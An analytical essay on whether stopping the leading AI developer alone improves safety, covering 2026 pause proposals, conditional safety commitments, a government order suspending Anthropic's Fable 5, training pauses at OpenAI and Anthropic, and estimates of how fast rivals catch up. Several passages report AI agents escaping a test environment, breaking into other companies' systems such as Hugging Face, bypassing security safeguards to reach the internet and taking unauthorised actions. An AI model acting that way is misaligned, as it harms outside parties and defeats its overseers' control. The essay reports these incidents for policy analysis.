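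On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, called for a coordinated way to pause the development of advanced AI. Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute, were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, they warned that an uncoordinated slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up. Companies would therefore need a way to check that their rivals had not secretly continued. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had argued a day earlier that no single company should decide the pace of AI.

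Anthropic made the case more fully in its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, most recently *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced. The one that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research, presumably because that research needs the newest models and the revenue from them. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

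In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition based on the same premise. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that, according to experts, a company slowing alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

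Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, and Willison later put the number of signatures at 1,324. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI blogger Mowshowitz reprinted an early count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. Signatories disagreed about what should happen next. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. These employees know the competitive pressure at first hand, but they work for the companies that would lose most from stopping alone.

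In a reply to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the online forum LessWrong, RogerDearnaley supposed that a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it moves quickly itself, but only 60% if a competitor does so instead. Such a company would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

That example assumes that the competitor takes over. Suppose instead that a halt passes the lead to the competitor with probability p. If the lead stays put, the extra safety work raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 85%. With a halt, the overall chance is

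85% × (1 − p) + 60% × p

This figure is above 80% only if p, the probability that a halt moves the lead, is below one in five. The value of p matters more than the invented percentages, and most of the aircraft groundings did not move the lead.

### What the safety policies promise

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

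Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. Instead, it has made commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations too.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, also allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's. According to Nolan, OpenAI has pledged to pause development at its highest risk tier, "critical", until it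 can build better controls.

Aircraft makers have no equivalent of these clauses. Boeing cannot relax a safety requirement just because a competitor has ignored it, since the regulator sets the requirement for both companies.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision inside Anthropic, replied that such specific commitments had been a mistake and that ambitious goals would work better. Even if Karnofsky is right, the new conditional pledge is harder to rely on because Anthropic withdrew the old one when competition made it difficult to keep.

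A deeper problem with stopping only if others do is that every company can give the same reason at the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. But a company that sincerely wants to stop if its rival does is in what game theorists call an assurance game. The table ranks the outcomes for one company in each game, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

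| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: company stops | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: company continues | 4 | 2 |
| Assurance game: company stops | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game: company continues | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by continuing whatever its rival does. Proof that the rival has stopped only makes continuing more attractive, so a joint halt would need penalties. In the assurance game, a company that can see its rival stopping wants to stop too, so good verification might be enough. Anthropic's conditional commitments make sense only in the assurance game. Its managers may well rank the outcomes that way, but investors hoping for a return on enormous spending might not.

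### Going slower without stopping

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also argued that a leading company can do some things alone. In September 2026, he proposed a three-step plan to slow how fast AI models improve in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies would give outside evaluators access to their work, much like an employee's, to check safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. Amodei made clear that pacing did not mean halting training.

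The argument for using a lead in this way is that a leader can stop for a while before its rival catches up, and that its lead does nothing for safety unless it uses the time for safety work. Amodei thinks this time is also more useful now than it used to be. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 to study the dangers of AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong.

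Amodei also expects other companies to copy a leader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits did so, those companies became much more interested in those practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for a company in the lead.

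Some evidence beyond Amodei's account supports this. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and laws in California, New York and the EU later drew on them. But a company gives up far less by adopting a framework than by halting. Anthropic's promise to pause was the part of its policy that would have been hard to keep, and the company dropped it before it had shown that others would follow a company that actually stopped.

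Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company trying to lead on safety by leading on capability encourages others to race on both, and that it could set the same example from second place. Amodei concedes much of this, agreeing that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a company that isn't leading can still influence others, though less strongly. He replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The November essay added another experiment, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to help develop the next ones.

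Amodei's figures show why a company could not do much more than this alone. The September essay put the useful amount of extra time at "even an extra year or two". The November essay, which StanislavKrym quotes, says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A leader that stopped for a year would therefore probably lose its place well before gaining the time Amodei wants.

Amodei also rejects a full stop, whether by one company or all of them, as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

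### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The US would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China's leadership seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless. It would then go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the US tried to slow China down.

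Under this plan, one country would pause alone, rather than one company. If every American company stopped, none could gain at another's expense, and the rivals still free to continue would be Chinese. The US could end the pause before China caught up.

Lifland's argument depends on how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and, as Lifland interprets him, believes a slowdown within the US might be enough. Lifland thinks the slowdown must last many years, much longer than the US lead over China, so it would require an agreement with China.

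Smaller steps would gain far less time. One of Amodei's legislative proposals would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model for AI research. In the AI Futures Project's model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks, if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that a single company's voluntary measures would delay full automation by only weeks.

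One objection is that a country that pauses before negotiations gives away part of what it has to offer, and China's developers could use the time to catch up while its diplomats talked. Lifland replies that the country could resume development, and that a government asking for a slowdown while its own companies race ahead will not be very convincing. Nobody can test this in advance, because it depends on how China's leaders interpret the pause.

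### Stopping a company that fails a safety test

Amodei and Lifland would both give governments a power like that of grounding an aircraft. Amodei's November essay proposed letting the government block a model's release, and even its training or use inside the company, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland agreed, although the science of measuring such risks is poor and officials would have to make disputed judgements.

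Mowshowitz took a similar position in July, opposing a forced slowdown for its own sake but supporting rules that would make an individual company pause if it failed safety requirements. OpenAI had just disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its models.

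An order of this kind partly addresses the worry about careless rivals. A rival in the same country could keep going only if it had passed the same test, so the halt would not benefit the company with the weakest precautions. The order would not restrain developers in other countries. The most capable models are likely to raise the most serious concerns, so the rule might stop the leader more often than other companies, even though it applies to all of them equally.

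### A halt on every developer

People who think that superintelligence could cause human extinction don't consider it enough to stop only the leading company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligent AI.

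Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, so the limit would bind a challenger as well as the leader. Members would also outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without the research ban, better methods could produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing, which would gradually defeat a limit on scale alone. People could keep using safe existing AI applications.

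Verification is a central part of the plan, so members would not have to trust each other. The plan addresses the fear that a rival will take the lead during a halt, because no developer in a member country could legally do so and other members would have a chance of detecting one that tried. Lifland names this draft as an example of the deal the US might seek during a pause.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* described even Anthropic's milder proposal as an "extremely complex process of AI arms control". Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to agree to it. Scientific American said that frontier AI's dependence on huge computing facilities would complicate monitoring or enforcing a slowdown. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they also have to work out what its chips are doing. Scher and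 colleagues accept that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

Supporters have two replies. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the petition, thinks the US and China would be enough to begin with because other countries would follow. Others argue for building a verification system early, which was the petition's main purpose, because nobody could negotiate and test one during an emergency.

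Nate Soares of MIRI thought the petition understated the danger. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about its safety in this way. This is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but a weaker reason to stop only one company, because closing one bridge does not help if people can drive onto an equally unsafe one beside it.

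Companies cannot easily agree among themselves to slow down either. Competition law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, because such agreements usually benefit the companies at their customers' expense. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust problems when signing the petition, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

### Whether a slowdown protects the largest companies

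People who worry more about concentrated power than about who leads have an objection based on the same suspicion. If the largest companies slow down together under rules they helped write, they can keep selling their existing models while the rules make it harder for anyone to overtake them. Economists use the term regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of it.

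The timing of the pause proposals does little to ease this suspicion. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when Anthropic made its June statement, and that Anthropic's offering could value it at nearly a trillion dollars. A promise that everyone will slow down might reassure investors who fear that a competitor will make the company's models obsolete.

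Most of the published evidence concerns AI regulation in general. *Who regulates AI*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that a patchwork of state laws would burden startups with costs that make it harder to compete with larger companies. A rule that costs $10 million a year to follow would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but 10% at a company with $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, so it has a stake in the argument, but its point about fixed costs is sound.

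In a related argument, Chilson (2025) told the US Congress that AI tools let small teams compete with much larger ones, so lawmakers who want competition should remove old barriers and resist adding new ones. But the barriers at the frontier are already high without regulation. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, observed that frontier research has outgrown what any single university can support, and called for a shared research programme funded by public and philanthropic money so that researchers could reach the frontier without joining one of a handful of companies.

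This objection applies better to a slowdown that covers every company than to a halt on the leader alone. An order that stopped only the leading company would hurt it rather than protect it, because its challengers would be free to catch up. The leader would benefit only if the halt also held back its rivals, for example by leading to permanent rules that newcomers could not afford to follow.

Supporters of regulation usually reply that rules can exempt small companies. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. But an exemption wide enough to let a challenger catch up also lets it take the lead with weaker safeguards. Governments could instead exempt companies only until their training passed a certain scale. That would protect small startups but still hold back the challengers closest to overtaking the leaders, and those challengers matter most for competition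 at the frontier.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as the size of the lead. Even a permanent halt to the leader's work would delay a dangerous capability only until the next company reached it. If that company is three months behind and keeps its usual pace, the world gains three months. Amodei and Lifland both think the leads are short, but they disagree about how much time safety requires, and so about whether a few months are worth having.

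Competitors' behaviour matters as much. Anthropic warns in its policy that they might carry on with weak safeguards, while Amodei's stories about recruitment suggest that they sometimes follow a good example. Lifland hopes that China would treat an American pause as an invitation to negotiate. The recruitment stories are poor evidence of how competitors would respond to a halt, because a company can copy a rival's safety practice without giving up much. The best evidence would be what competitors did after a company actually stopped.

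It also matters whether the companies share the hazard. Amodei wrote that incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. If they all have the same fault, stopping one is like grounding the Comet when every other jet has the same weak cabin. Passing the lead to a rival would then make the world neither safer nor more dangerous. That undercuts the main reason companies give for refusing to stop alone, which holds only if the leader is safer than the company behind it.

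## What happened when single AI companies stopped

In June 2026 the US government took one company's best AI models off the market for almost three weeks. In the following months the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each paused or delayed some of their training. Published figures don't show either company losing its place to the other because of a halt. But the halts were short, most were partial, and some of the training pauses overlapped, so rivals had little chance to take advantage.

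### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic is the closest an AI leader has come to being grounded. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The Next Web reported that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark and topped Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed on sale.

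The government issued the order after Amazon researchers obtained information from Fable 5 about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic replied that the software flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. If that is right, the government stopped one company for a weakness that its rivals shared. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and customers began to get Fable 5 back the next day.

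With Fable 5 gone, GPT-5.5 became the strongest model that customers could use. OpenAI, the main rival, had a better model, GPT-5.6, but the government required a restricted preview before its general release, so OpenAI sold the older model throughout the halt. Techzine reported that only 20 approved organisations had access to GPT-5.6 and that OpenAI expected to release it to everyone on 9 July.

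The halt still deprived Anthropic of much of its time as sole leader. Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the order and for eight days between its return and GPT-5.6's planned release. Without the order, it would have been on sale for 30 days before that release, assuming OpenAI kept to the same date. By 12 July, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) considered Sol, the best version of GPT-5.6, clearly in Fable's class. He saw Anthropic's decision to extend subscribers' access to Fable 5 as a response to Sol.

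### What customers did in June and July

Ramp and Slash, which provide businesses with payment cards, publish figures on their customers' AI spending. The table combines Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis* with Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026). The May figures are the June figures minus the changes that Ramp reported for June.

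| | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses paying Anthropic (Ramp) | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| US businesses paying OpenAI (Ramp) | 39.6% | 39.5% | 39.7% |
| Anthropic's share of AI spending (Slash) | – | 47.6% | 67.9% |
| OpenAI's share of AI spending (Slash) | – | 49.9% | 30.0% |

On Ramp's measure, Anthropic gained customers in the month of the halt and OpenAI did not. But Ramp counts a business as a customer if it pays anything at all, so a company that kept a Claude subscription while moving most of its work to ChatGPT would count as a customer of both.

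Slash measures spending, so it should be better at detecting such a move. Its data show OpenAI narrowly ahead in June and far behind in July. If customers had simply switched from Anthropic to OpenAI for a few weeks and then come back, total AI spending should have stayed about level, but Slash's index of it fell from 782 in May to 474 in June, then rose to 990 in July. Multiplying the index by each company's share shows that OpenAI's revenue from these customers rose by about a quarter in July, while Anthropic's roughly tripled. Slash warns that occasional large bills make its monthly figures volatile, so neither month is a reliable guide on its own.

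Revenue figures suggest a brief setback for Anthropic. In *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, the Financial Times journalist Hammond (2026) reported that the order was the main reason Anthropic's growth suffered in June, but that it then recovered. Anthropic's annualised revenue (a month's revenue scaled up to a year) rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. OpenAI's rose by 35% between the start of July and late August, to more than $40 billion. Hammond linked that increase to GPT-5.6, which went on general sale after the halt ended.

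Fable 5 itself sold poorly after its return. In its first month back, it accounted for about 11% of spending on Anthropic's models by businesses in Ramp's data, and brought in about three-quarters as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did for OpenAI. The order may have contributed, because the new safeguards sent some routine coding requests to an older, weaker model. But Fable 5 also cost about twice as much as Sol, and the analysts and investors Hammond spoke to thought price and performance mattered more than politics. Ramp's chief economist also blamed data retention rules imposed by the government, but Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that 30-day retention was already its own policy.

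Many customers who passed over Fable 5 bought another Anthropic model. The cheaper Opus 5, which came out in late July, soon overtook it in business spending. Anthropic stayed ahead of OpenAI throughout in its share of US businesses. In August that share rose again, to 43.8%, and the lead widened, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

The order gave investors another reason to worry, because it showed that Washington could shut off a company's best product at a few hours' notice. The forecasting company FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It expected regulators to spend longer on the company's disclosures and was less concerned about lost demand. Anthropic's prospectus warned that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns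 govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But its shares were trading by November, well before the forecast's deadline.

### Blocks by one customer or one country

The US government had already shut Anthropic out of part of the market in February. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department and its partners could then no longer use Anthropic's products. Fortune reported that by September the Pentagon was giving three million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Rivals evidently supplied a customer that Anthropic could not, though the Pentagon might have bought from them anyway. The loss was small compared with Anthropic's growth, since its revenue rose almost sevenfold between January and August.

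National regulators have also blocked single chatbots. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Search and network data showed a rise in the use of tools that bypass internet blocks, so many Italians probably kept using ChatGPT. They had fewer alternatives than they would now, because Google had not yet released its Bard chatbot in Italy.

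In a separate study, Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in the least exposed. That seems a large effect for a four-week block that people could evade, and other news may have affected the same companies. Customers could not evade the June 2026 halt by pretending to be in another country, because Anthropic had switched off the models everywhere.

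Other companies' halts have mostly affected one feature or region, and none of these examples stopped a company from training its next model. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people in February 2024, after it produced historically inaccurate ones, and began restoring the feature that August. Meta postponed its AI assistant in the EU in 2024 after privacy regulators objected, and launched it there in March 2025. Italy ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about ten weeks that spring.

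### Two pauses that overlapped

OpenAI's first safety pause affected training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. At the time of publication, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, an unreleased model with possibly dangerous hacking abilities.

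OpenAI made these decisions itself. When it slowed Astra's release in early August, it voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the cost will continue because the new monitoring needs, by OpenAI's estimate, about 20% as much computing as the model activity it checks.

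But much of OpenAI's research continued during the pause. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher at the company reached a record in mid-August. This shows that a company can stop its riskiest work without stopping all its research. The pause may still have set OpenAI back, since many small experiments can't replace one very large training run, and OpenAI was doing smaller tests because it had put the large run on hold.

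Anthropic at first seemed to be carrying on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. Two weeks later Anthropic revealed that it had paused work too. After its models took unauthorised actions during security tests, it had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of those models and, briefly, its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of the training had resumed by September, but some high-risk parts were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

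Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped building new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) dates the start of these moves to April, so they were not all a response to the summer's incidents.

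Both leaders had slowed down for at least part of the summer, and outsiders knew about only one of them, so August is a poor test of whether a rival gains when one company stops. Anthropic's share of US businesses grew by only 0.3 percentage points that month, after 1.1 in July, but business adoption of AI slowed generally. A pause in training should affect sales mainly when the next model arrives late, and the August figures are too early to show that.

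Other large companies did not visibly rush to take advantage of the pauses. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology writer Siegler (2026) noted that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier. He thought Google had fallen behind again. He also raised less flattering explanations for the slowdown, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to control spending before going public. Either would mean that the companies gave up less by pausing than it appeared, because they would have had to hold back anyway.

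In September, OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 12 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quoted Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreeing with Amodei, but neither man's statement committed his company to stop anything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work was one reason not to go public in 2026. Berkowitz saw no similar shift in China.

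### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay.

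Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones, but it can use the model immediately for safety and security research. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Amodei called the measures experiments, so the company can end them.

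Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay sets Anthropic back. A commenter called Archimedes suggested that the company might just have finished pretraining a group of models and moved its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter thought an employee would expose such a public claim if it were false. Moving senior researchers to other work is harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle, so the delay is less likely to be purely cosmetic.

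OpenAI did not announce a matching delay. The same day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). If OpenAI trains at full speed until January while Anthropic waits, the delay could be a better test than the summer was, but the results would appear only when both companies release their next models.

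Investors reacted sooner. Parekh relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement. That would be surprising if investors expected the delay to send customers to OpenAI, but the shares were already recovering before Amodei's essay appeared. They had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, and an 8% rise to $98.85 implies a previous close of about $91.50, at least 10% above that low.

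The essay also proposed legislation, which investors may have cared about more than the delay. An event study could not settle this, because Anthropic had been listed too briefly to establish how its shares normally behave. OpenAI had no listed shares, so nobody could check whether investors expected the main rival to gain.

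## Where the aircraft comparison holds for AI and where it fails

The AI halts of 2026 lasted weeks, so they are a poor guide to an order that stops the frontier AI leader for a year or more. Aviation offers halts of 14, 20 and 54 months, but those cases apply to AI only where the same conditions hold. In both industries, a long halt threatens a short lead, and scarce computing limits AI companies much as full factories limited Airbus. The comparison fails in two respects, because an AI rival keeps improving its product during the halt and may well share the hazard that led to the halt.

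### How far behind the rivals are

The leading American AI companies' models are very close in ability. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of ability. Between 19 February and 16 April 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model that scored about 156 on it. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the index can't rank the three.

China is further back. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Many estimates of China's position actually measure open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because Chinese companies make the best ones.

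Researchers measure the gap in several ways. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the date when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open model's score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can finish. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at cybersecurity skills. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared one Chinese model with the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

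| Comparison | Date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | February–April 2026 | under 2 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 and the US frontier | April 2026 | 8 months | Digital Watch |
| Open and closed models, general ability | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, task length | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
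| Best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) and the frontier | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best US open model (Amazon Ergo) and the frontier | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the gap at 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure is probably closer to the truth.

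How far open models lag also depends on when the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the gap has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model.

Estimates of China's position have also changed considerably within a few months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of front-end coding. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments, found the same model significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at cybersecurity. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported talk of China slipping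 back, possibly by up to nine months.

All these figures describe released models. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so a regulator with only public scores might not know which company was leading.

Boeing had one serious rival in 2019, while an AI leader has many. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counted three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China. Anyone judging a halt on the leader therefore has to consider how soon the fastest rival would catch up, even if most rivals slow down.

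### Six weeks and twenty months

If a leader is g months ahead, a halt of h months leaves it with a lead of g − s·h, where s is the rival's pace as a share of normal. The table applies this formula to two halts, one as long as Anthropic's pretraining delay and one as long as the MAX grounding. Three months is a fair guess for the gap to the nearest American rival, and nine months is the midpoint of Amodei's range for the gap to China.

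| Gap before the halt | Rival's pace (s) | After six weeks | After 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 1.6 months ahead | 17 months behind |
| 3 months | 0.5 | 2.3 months ahead | 7 months behind |
| 9 months | 1 | 7.6 months ahead | 11 months behind |
| 9 months | 0.5 | 8.3 months ahead | 1 month behind |

The leader keeps its place in every six-week halt but loses it in every 20-month one. A nine-month lead would last through a 20-month halt only if rivals worked at less than 45% of their usual pace, and a three-month lead only if they worked at less than 15%.

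These results apply only to an order that stops all the company's research. Anthropic's six-week delay stopped one stage of training. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, this delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic itself lost roughly that much time, it gave up about 6% of six weeks' progress.

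If the halted company works at a share r of its usual pace, its remaining lead is g − (s − r)·h, where g is its lead before the halt, s is the rival's pace and h is the length of the halt. An order might forbid the company to release models but let it continue research at 80% of its usual pace. Against a rival at full pace, a 20-month halt would then shorten its lead by four months, instead of the 20 it would lose if all work stopped. A nine-month lead would shrink to five months, and a three-month lead would become a one-month deficit. In the second case the rival would still take the lead, but the company could plausibly regain it with its next model.

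A month of progress also matters far more in AI than in aviation. When the MAX returned after 20 months, Airbus was still selling essentially the same A320neo. An AI rival would keep replacing its models over a period that long.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can finish half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a rival's progress during a halt of h months is

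growth factor = 2^(h/3.6)

At this rate, the length of the tasks AI models can manage grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks and 47 in 20 months. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so in 20 months they would manage tasks of up to about 1,270 hours, or eight months of full-time work.

The second result depends heavily on the doubling time, because 20 months contain more than five doublings. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. Even a change of up to 10% either way would put the 20-month factor anywhere from 33 to 72. Mozilla fitted a longer doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which lowers the 20-month factor to 12 but the six-week factor only from 1.3 to 1.2.

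The extrapolation also assumes that the trend lasts another 20 months and that the rival could keep up with it alone. The trend is based on the best models from any company, so a single rival might well be slower.

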